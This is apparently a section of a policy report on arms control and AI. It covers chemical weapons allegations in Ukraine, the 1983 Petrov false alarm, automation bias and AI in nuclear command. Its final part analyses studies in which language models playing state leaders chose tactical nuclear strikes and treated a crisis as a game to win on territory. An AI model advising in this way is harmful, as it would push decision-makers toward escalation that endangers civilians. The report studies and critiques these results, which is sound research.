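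A shared vocabulary joined the three subjects. Dean used the word "norm" for the chemical ban, for the measures in the declaration and for human control of nuclear weapons, and he spoke of responsibility and stability throughout. But of the three, only the chemical ban is a treaty obligation with inspectors who check compliance. Dean also moved from AI to chemical threats in consecutive sentences, so a listener could easily have assumed the two were related.

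Dean had an obvious occasion to connect them four weeks later, when he visited the OPCW in The Hague on 30 May and met its director-general, Fernando Arias. According to the OPCW (2024), Arias raised the risks and opportunities of new technology, including AI. In the remarks quoted, Dean promised American support for the convention and spoke of transparency and accountability, but did not mention AI. A press release covers only part of a meeting, so he may have discussed AI in private.

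The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) does link AI to chemical weapons in its 2025 yearbook, but its concern is that some civilian AI models could help malicious people obtain the knowledge to develop and use chemical and other prohibited weapons. The Political Declaration covers what armed forces do, so it would not apply to a company that sells such a model or to a terrorist who uses one. Norms for military AI would therefore do little to reduce this threat to the chemical weapons ban, even if it is real.

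### Chloropicrin and tear gas in Ukraine

Dean's "growing threats" probably included Russia's conduct in Ukraine. *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2024) describes two findings that the State Department announced the day before his briefing. The first was that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent that severely irritates the eyes, skin and lungs, against Ukrainian forces. Armies used chloropicrin in the First World War, and the convention lists it in Schedule 3. The second was that Russia had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, which the convention forbids.

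The department said this was not an isolated incident and that Russian forces probably wanted to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. The Star's *Russia breached global chemical weapons ban in Ukraine war, US says* (2024) explained that civilians can usually run from tear gas, but a soldier in a trench without a gas mask must either flee under fire or risk suffocating. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons programs, including a specialised military unit. The Kremlin denied the accusations.

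The OPCW was more cautious. On 7 May it said that the accusations Russia and Ukraine had made against each other were "insufficiently substantiated" and that neither country had formally asked it to investigate, according to Reuters (2024). On 24 April, Ukraine's parliament had ratified an agreement that gave OPCW teams a legal basis for visits to analyse samples.

Ukraine then asked for several visits, which led to three reports:

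- On 18 November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade from a trench and in soil next to it.
- On 14 February 2025 it reported CS in samples from three alleged incidents of October 2024 in the Dnipropetrovsk region, as the OPCW (2025) announced that day. The OPCW's full text (2025) lists CS or related compounds in all the grenades from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position, and CS or its breakdown products in soil and vegetation.
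- On 20 June 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported on an incident of 28 February 2025 near the village of Mariivka, in the same region. Laboratories again confirmed CS, according to a statement that Ukraine (2025) made to the organisation that July.

These reports support the second American finding more than the first. They confirm tear gas at the front but do not establish that anyone used chloropicrin. Laboratory results also do not show who threw the grenades. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* noted that the second report did not identify who was responsible. Ukraine argued that the grenades, marked RG-Vo, came from Russian factories.

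The three reports cover five alleged incidents, while Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March 2026 that it had documented more than 12,500. By November its count had passed 14,000, including 3,000 cases in which soldiers needed medical attention.

On 17 November 2026 the OPCW's members received a Ukrainian report, prepared with the organisation's help, which concluded that Russian forces had dropped a canister of CS tear gas from a drone onto Ukrainian troops in September 2024. The report relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, described this as the first investigation to connect the tear gas to the Russian military. The OPCW considered that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but Russia's envoy claimed that the report rested on a fabricated post, according to Vivdych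 (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Eight days later, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of toxic chemicals in the war and for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators (Reuters, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent*).

Russia also accuses Ukraine. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, carried a claim that Ukrainian forces used munitions filled with chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April 2026.

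The chemical attacks alleged in Ukraine did not require AI. Chloropicrin has been a battlefield weapon for more than a century, and police forces around the world use CS. The OPCW's laboratories identified the CS, but proving who had used it was harder. An AI system that designed an unlisted nerve agent would instead create a problem of detection. The allegations may show that the ban is under strain, but they are not evidence that AI threatens it.

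### How far Dean's colleagues went

Jenkins made a fuller case for norms than Dean did. She argued that AI called for new kinds of arms control measures "to supplement more traditional measures", and she was concerned about systems that were poorly designed, tested too little or run by operators who did not understand their limits. She also said inspection would be difficult because AI is a general-purpose technology and much of the innovation happens in companies and open research communities, so a military application may lack the "fingerprints" that inspectors look for. Dean never stated this point, which is premise N4 of the nuclear argument.

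In the same essay, Jenkins cited chemical weapons as evidence that arms control works. The world's declared stockpiles totalled 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW, and the last of them was destroyed on 7 July 2023. Like Dean, she did not suggest that AI threatened this achievement.

Alexandra Bell, the deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, connected AI with nuclear risk more directly. In Bell (2024), *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, a speech in Geneva on 25 July, she called human control a "clear red line" for AI and automation. She quoted the 2022 pledge in full, including the word "informing", which Dean's version had left out. She also thought AI could make nuclear relations more stable by giving leaders better information or helping inspectors verify treaties. She did not mention chemical weapons.

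Bell listed four steps that Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had proposed for the P5 in 2023: crisis communication channels, notices of missile launches, openness about nuclear policy and budgets, and a human in the loop for nuclear command and control. The five had not agreed on them. Bell also said that Congress had ordered an independent "Failsafe" review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems, which could recommend safeguards against unauthorised or inadvertent use. Dean was right that the United States could not negotiate limits by itself, but it could look for faults in its own systems without Russian or Chinese cooperation.

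### What the Trump administration kept

Thomas DiNanno, who now holds Jenkins's old post, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a different account of arms control on 24 March 2026. He said in his written statement, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), that agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. He argued that without those qualities, or the will to deal with violations, they offer only "the illusion of security".

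| Subject | Biden officials, 2023–24 | DiNanno, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Russia should resume implementing it | It was flawed and no longer in the US interest |
| New nuclear agreements | They need a willing partner | They need "active and willing partners" |
| Chemical weapons | Support the OPCW and the ban | Strengthen the OPCW, uphold the norm and destroy what remains of Syria's Assad-era program |
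| Main danger from AI | Careless or unsuitable use by armed forces | Malicious use by adversaries |
| AI as a tool for verification | Worth exploring | The president wants an AI verification system for the treaty banning biological weapons |
| Political Declaration | A basis for international norms | No mention |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | China and Russia should make the same promise | No mention |

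The new administration therefore continued to appeal for a willing partner and support the OPCW. The testimony did not mention promoting norms for military AI, which is consistent with the American refusal to sign the text at A Coruña the month before. But this omission does not prove that the administration has abandoned the policy. Two months later, it repeated the pledge to keep a human in the loop in its report to the NPT conference, although other governments cannot verify or enforce that pledge.

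The State Department has also split Dean's agenda between two bureaus. A 2025 reorganisation merged his former bureau with the one for nonproliferation, and the combined bureau handles nuclear and chemical weapons. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats leads on threats from AI. DiNanno oversees both, so he could still bring the subjects together, but in his testimony he described AI policy as countering adversaries and promoting American AI security as the "international gold standard".

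### Do norms supplement treaties or replace them?

Stewart's interviewers asked her why the United States was not working for a legally binding agreement on military AI. She denied that it was opposed to such an agreement and said she could see a place for one "eventually". She argued that governments did not yet agree on what counts as AI, and that the technology was changing so quickly that a treaty might soon be out of date. She made a similar criticism of a Russian and Chinese proposal to ban weapons in space, saying it had no accepted definition of such a weapon and no way to verify compliance.

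Stewart's preferred model was the American campaign against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which scatter debris in orbit. The United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct such tests with missiles launched from the ground. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject and nine voted against. By the time of the interview, 37 countries had made the commitment through a national statement or legislation. She hoped this would make a binding agreement easier to reach.

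This model is harder to apply to AI, for a reason Stewart herself gave. If a government broke its promise and destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile, other countries would see it, but they could not see an air force skip the tests on its warning software.

Stewart also compared AI with chemical weapons. She said governments had needed to update the schedules and it was "great" that the convention allowed this, but AI did not even have a standard definition. The comparison partly undermines her argument, because the general purpose criterion covers poisons not yet on the schedules. A treaty on AI in nuclear forces could work similarly without defining AI, for example by requiring a person to confirm any warning of attack before it reaches the head of state, whatever software produced it. The treaty would still need a way to check compliance, and Stewart's objection holds there,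 because a laboratory can identify CS in a soil sample, but no comparable test can show whether an officer really examined a warning.

Critics of the voluntary approach can point out that "eventually" has no date attached, and that a government can cite its support for norms when asked for a treaty. A norm may also fail to settle an actual dispute. Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart about reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review, and whether this was the automation bias that the declaration warns against. She said she could not speak about those reports. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a member can ask the OPCW to examine evidence, as Ukraine did, though the examination may take years and may not identify the culprit.

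Still, there is little sign that AI norms displaced nuclear limits. Washington was offering Moscow talks on a successor to New START while it promoted the declaration, and Moscow refused because of Ukraine. States can also pursue norms and treaties together, as Austria did when it pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons while chairing one of the declaration's working groups.

The declaration could not supplement a treaty on military AI, because none existed. It was all that Washington had to offer, and it would fail DiNanno's test of being verifiable and enforceable. An AI treaty would also fail that test unless someone found a way to inspect military software. The only verification project DiNanno described would use AI to check for biological weapons rather than inspect military software.

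## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and AI in nuclear warning

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls the incident the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly triggered nuclear war. People who worry about AI in nuclear forces often cite it to support premise N2, which holds that AI shortens decision-making in a crisis or adds errors to it.

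### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was working a 12-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that housed the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The satellites, known as Oko ("eye"), were designed to detect the infrared glow of missile exhausts over the American launch fields. They were meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to respond, because Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would pick them up only later in their flight.

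The alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and NATO was preparing to deploy missiles in West Germany that could hit the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and the computers reported one intercontinental missile coming from the United States. Petrov suspected a computer error. The computers then reported four more missiles. After about five minutes he decided the alarm was false and recorded a malfunction, though accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that night.

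Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He had learned in training to expect a first strike of hundreds of missiles, because an attacker would want to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and five missiles could not do that. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had also found nothing. This was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon, but it became stronger as the minutes passed.

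Petrov also insisted until the end of his life that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic, and had told himself that he would not cause a third world war, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). An armed force can hardly teach its officers that gut feeling, though it can teach them how large an attack to expect. Few would want to train officers who refuse to report an attack. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles could also have failed, because an enemy might open with a handful aimed at the leadership, and an officer who reasoned as he did would dismiss the warning.

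Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had caused the false alarm. RFE/RL reported that a program designed to filter out such reflections had failed. Engineers later dealt with the problem by checking the satellites' reports against those of a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

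### What one false alarm can prove

Petrov could not launch anything. If he had reported an attack, the warning would have gone to his commanders and then to the political leadership under Yuri Andropov. Any of them could have asked why the Americans had sent only five missiles, or waited to see whether radar confirmed the attack. In every known nuclear command system, according to Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the national leader decides whether to launch and a human chain of command passes the decision on.

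Those further checks might not have worked. Soviet strategy called for immediate retaliation on warning of an attack, and Petrov was sure nobody above him would have contradicted his report. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said that Andropov deeply distrusted American leaders. For these reasons, Petrov probably made nuclear war less likely that night, but nobody can know whether he prevented one.

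The incident is also weak evidence about AI. The software at Serpukhov-15 did not use machine learning, as Horowitz acknowledges. The false alarm shows that an automated warning system can report a convincing but false attack because of something its designers failed to filter out, but not whether a modern system would make such errors more or less often. It also does not show how often such errors happened, because the public learned of this one only after a Soviet general described it in the 1990s, and other false alarms may have stayed secret.

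The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* stretches the story much further. It goes from Petrov to claiming that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying systems that are faster, more confident and more opaque than his console. The events of 1983 cannot support a claim about nine countries today. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

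The incident is mixed evidence about how warning technology affects the time for decisions. The satellites raised a false alarm, but they raised it early, and Petrov used some of that time to wait for radar.

### How often an alarm would be genuine

A simple calculation helps explain why Petrov was right to be sceptical and why a better machine could still mislead his successors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

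Over a million days, which is about 2,700 years, one would expect one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

So only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, even though the system catches 99% of attacks, because real attacks are so rare. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000.

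| | Original system | With a tenfold cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

The improved system is much better, but 99 of every 100 alarms are still false. An officer using the original system might see several false alarms in a career and learn to check each one. Many officers using the improved system would retire without seeing any, so an officer facing a first alarm might assume it was real.

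The tenfold cut in false alarms therefore makes the world safer only if officers become less than ten times as likely to confirm each one. Suppose that under the original system they confirmed one false alarm in 100, so that the leadership received a false report of an attack about once in 270 years. Under the improved system, the leadership would receive one about once in 2,700 years if the officers stayed as sceptical as before. If they came to trust the system so much that they confirmed one false alarm in five, it would receive one about once in 140 years, twice as often as under the original system.

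An alarm is also more likely to be genuine in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day were one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would be genuine about half the time, and one from the improved system about nine times in ten. An officer who believed the improved system would usually be right, but the leadership would also be more willing to act on the one alarm in ten that was false. Nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a particular day, so officers have to guess how much to trust an alarm.

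A second sensor can help more than a better program. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the original satellites, and its errors are independent of theirs. On an ordinary day, an alarm from both would be genuine about half the time, compared with one time in 1,000 for an alarm from the satellites alone. This benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons, and an officer can use it only by seeing whether they agree. A program that merges their data into one estimate could hide a disagreement.

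### Evidence on automation bias

In an interview on Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz illustrates automation bias with users who treat an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 90% or 95% of the time. He argues that the danger grows as algorithms improve, because people soon notice when a program is no better than a coin toss but find it harder to challenge one that is right nine times in ten.

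Experiments support the idea that advice from a good machine can make people perform worse. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and participants without it did better. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other indicators that were 100% valid.

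Petrov avoided the second kind of mistake, though he had less information than the participants did. Any of his indicators could have been wrong, and for the first few minutes the radar could not have shown whether the attack was real.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that automation bias depends on how much people know about AI. Those who knew almost nothing tended to distrust the algorithm, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. Training should therefore help, but a short course could leave an officer more prone to the bias than no course. A president may also know less about the software than the officers who use it daily, and would have only minutes to question its output.

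Armed forces have made this mistake in combat. Horowitz attributes friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 partly to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. But these cases and the experiments cannot show how often a nuclear warning officer would make the same error. The officer might be more careful because of the stakes, or less careful because of the time pressure.

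In Horowitz's model, people often trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Petrov doesn't fit the first stage, because the newness of the satellites was one reason he doubted them. Horowitz thinks trusting a technology slightly too little might be helpful when it is used to detect missile attacks.

### What nuclear forces say about their use of AI

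The commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse and interpret vast streams of data. In October 2024, an earlier commander said that advanced AI and data analytics provided "decision advantage" and improved deterrence, and he saw potential for closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. Both statements appear in Daryl Kimball's July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, published by the Arms Control Association. In the passage Kimball quotes, the 2026 commander does not specify whether AI helps to detect missile launches.

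Air Force and Space Force officers gave more detail at a symposium in 2025. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, they discussed using AI to process intelligence and manage maintenance and logistics, and thought it could also speed up decision-making and help orders reach the forces. They stressed that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, and that people would always be in the loop or "at least on the loop". A person on the loop supervises a machine that can act without approval. For everything short of the launch decision, this is a weaker assurance than the American pledge to keep a human in the loop.

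The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that AI is already used in maintaining the American warhead stockpile and in some components of NC3. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes AI-enabled systems that monitor airspace and track threats as part of early warning, but a system that monitors aircraft may do little to identify a ballistic missile launch.

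Much less information is available from outside the United States. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar, who warned in January 2025 that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems could complicate decisions and raise doubts about the system in an emergency. He was not speaking for China's nuclear forces. In the interview on Texas National Security Review's podcast, Horowitz said he had no idea what North Korea thought about the subject.

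Premise N1 is that militaries are adding AI to nuclear warning, command and surveillance. Therefore, the evidence for it is good for data analysis in the United States, but much weaker for missile warning and for other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades and predicts that the use of machine learning will grow. AI may spread into nuclear systems even where a government tries to keep it out. Horowitz argues that nuclear and conventional forces share some sensors, so AI adopted for conventional war can also affect what nuclear commanders see.

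### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union also built a system to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Researchers disagree about how this system, called Perimeter, worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most accounts, Horowitz explains, it would have worked as follows:

1. On detecting a nuclear attack, Perimeter would notify the Soviet General Staff and look for a response.
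2. If none came, it would transfer the authority to launch to local commanders.
3. It would then fire communication rockets to send those commanders the order to strike the United States.

The American system for sending launch orders also automated their delivery, but a person had to activate it first.

Perimeter could in theory have made a false alarm like the one in 1983 less dangerous. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate may feel forced to launch on warning. If retaliation will follow even after the leader's death, the leader has less reason to hurry and can wait to see whether any warheads land. An enemy also gains less by killing the leadership first. Hidden missile submarines are stabilising for the same reason.

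On these accounts, a false alarm alone would not have set Perimeter off, because the General Staff would still have been there to respond. But the system would have had to tell whether the General Staff was dead or its communications had failed. A false detection during a conventional attack on those communications could have looked like a real nuclear strike. The local commanders might then have been the only people who could refuse the order, and they would have had little information of their own to question it.

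Automated retaliation also cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. People still disagree about whether Perimeter was fully deployed, which makes its effect on American behaviour hard to assess. The system did not depend on modern AI. Adding AI might improve its ability to recognise an attack, but would not identify the reason for a loss of communication.

Horowitz expects automation to tempt governments that doubt their second-strike forces, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. They may fear that a fast conventional attack could destroy their leadership before it can give an order. Governments with more secure forces, such as the United States, have less reason to risk automation.

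### Could AI give leaders more time?

Two essays in the Texas National Security Review discuss how AI might improve nuclear warning. Lin wrote in 2025 that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, but that it could also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances. Horowitz made a fuller case for the benefits in 2026, but he does not conclude that AI will make nuclear relations more stable.

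The argument is that missiles are getting faster, which leaves leaders less time between launch and impact. A program that recognises a launch sooner could give them some of that time back. Leaders could then reason about the warning instead of making a snap judgement, and might be less likely to answer a false alarm with a real attack. A better program might also have recognised the reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983.

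Horowitz adds that critics should compare AI with the officers who do the job now, who also make mistakes when they are tired or badly trained. Critics often point out that a warning program would have to train on simulated attacks, but human officers train on simulations too. He is relatively confident that a program could learn to recognise a missile launch because it is a distinct event. Chris McGuire, a former US official, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, arguing that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and would greatly benefit early warning, but that the decision to launch must stay with the president.

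AI can only save time that people or older software now spend processing the data. If a satellite already reports a launch within moments, AI may save little time. Any extra minutes would also help only if leaders used them to deliberate. The American officers who spoke in 2025 wanted faster decision-making, and Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association speech that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them.

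More accurate sensors would not protect against every false alarm either. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. A person or program would need other information to recognise the error. A program with direct links to the radars and satellites might have detected that they were reporting nothing, so Lin's conclusion depends on how engineers connect the system, but it shows why reading sensor data quickly and accurately may not be enough.

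Missile warning does poorly on Lin's own tests for lower-risk uses of AI. He favours uses in which mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review the output, and someone can check it against the facts. Predicting when a missile part will need replacing meets all three conditions reasonably well. Missile warning fails the first two. It does better on the third, since whether a missile has been launched is a matter of fact, but officers may find out too late.

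Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan accepts that AI could have some stabilising effects. But in a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he concludes that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits. In an article for the Arms Control Association, he also argued for applying the precautionary principle, partly because no current model or simulation can capture how the whole of NC3 would behave in a real crisis.

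The Federation of American Scientists concluded from its 2025 workshop that American NC3 was not ready for rapid adoption of AI. It also found that nobody had tested AI's promised gains in decision time and stability against other approaches that might achieve them with less risk. One such approach is an independent second sensor. Another, which Lin mentions without recommending, is to give up missiles in silos. A government without silo missiles would not have to decide whether to launch them before an attack destroyed them, so it could wait longer after an alarm.

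## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike the Soviet satellites that reported an attack in 1983, a language model can give advice on how to respond. Since 2024, researchers have studied what these models choose when they play state leaders in a crisis. The best-known result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulated crises. His count includes some moves that were only threats, and one of the models he tested later chose nuclear use almost never in one experiment and almost always in another.

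### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run invented countries and scored how far the models' actions escalated a conflict. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models escalated in some form and in ways that were hard to predict. Some used nuclear weapons, though rarely.

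*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among team members or simply state what the team would do. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players. Payne cites this study as evidence that models are significantly more aggressive than experts, but the agreement on about half of the actions makes the evidence more mixed than that.

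### How Payne's games worked

Payne wanted longer contests, so that each side could build a reputation and learn from the other's. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

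The models chose from 30 moves, running from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each move but not the number that the program used to rank it. Both sides moved at the same time, and each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
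3. It announced a move in public and chose its actual move, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both moves, shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further, and reduced both sides' forces.
5. If a side had made a nuclear move, even just a signal, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed the move one to three steps higher. The opponent did not learn that it was an accident.

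A side won outright when its lead in territory reached five points. In the games with deadlines, if neither side had won outright by the last turn, the side with more territory won.

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the prompt told each side that its opponent wanted to overthrow its government, and set a limit of 20 turns. On turn 17 GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it announced a direct nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. By turn 19 it was behind on territory with one turn left. Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated this choice by three steps, to an attack on Gemini's capital and cities, and the game ended.

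### What the 95% figure counts

In one passage Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and in another as the share in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the first meaning in its headline and quoted Payne giving the second. Most news reports used the second, including Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games*.

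The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use represents 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In each of the other 20, at least one side reached 450 on the program's hidden scale, the value assigned to a limited nuclear strike on a military target. But two of the moves above 450 are threats, so a model could be counted as using nuclear weapons without launching any. One, at 850, targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other, at 950, is a final warning.

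Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened strategic strikes though nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody used one later, then nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. Accidents may also have inflated the count, since his tally of all-out wars includes moves that reached that level only by accident. He has put the full results online, so others can recount them.

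The figures for each model are lower than 95% because a game counted toward the 95% if either side crossed the threshold. Each model appears 14 times, with its game against itself counted twice.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
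| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Long games also give the models many chances to cross the line. These games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being at 450 or above, the share of games with at least one such choice would be:

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96

The models' choices were not independent, but this shows that a rate of 95% per game does not require a high rate per move. Payne records 28 choices at 450 or above before the final turn of a game. The final turns of the 21 games could have added at most 42 more, for a total of no more than 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%.

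All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, an accident turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack, though GPT-5.2 had chosen tactical strikes in one of those games and a final warning in the other. An online critique highlighted these accidents in its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

In *Shall we play a game?*, a short article for the university, Payne (2026) wrote that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the full paper, 25% is the rate after any nuclear move, including signals. For moves at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. These lower rates, if anything, strengthen his conclusion that nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down.

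### Deadlines, prompts and scoring

GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of those in games with deadlines. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and won three-quarters of its games under a deadline. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer, made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

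Payne acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, and several of the games with deadlines had higher stakes. A model told that it has 20 turns to save its government from destruction may be responding to the threat, the deadline or both. Payne mentions earlier runs of one scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, but those runs are not among the 21 games.

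Some of the prompts strongly encouraged nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack on turn 4 of this scenario. It's debatable whether a model that does what its briefing recommends has shown a tendency of its own. But the prompt did not determine the result, because Claude opened the same scenario by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, citing the only moderate reliability of the intelligence it had been given.

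The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory move gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Eight of the 30 moves were concessions, and no model chose one. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose. A simpler explanation is that a side that conceded would have fallen behind on territory. GPT-5.2's rationale for its strikes on turn 19 refers to "endgame logic" and to territory as "the only victory metric", so the model was evidently treating the crisis as a game to be won. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths, which a real leader would have to consider.

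### Do the models escalate, or do the games?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this question by two researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves in their own words. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In the third version, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

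They suggest that escalation may depend on a game's goals rather than on the models' dispositions. But they ran each version only a few times, and their set-up, unlike Payne's, left goals open and had no menu of moves, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), in War on the Rocks, attribute the escalation to the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises wind down. A model might then repeat familiar stories instead of assessing the situation it is given. League and Dawson saw something like this in Napoleonic games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The states in Payne's games resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with a young, Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable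 premier of humble origins. Payne replies that if the models were merely repeating Cold War history, they would have behaved alike and stopped short of nuclear use.

### The same model in other tests

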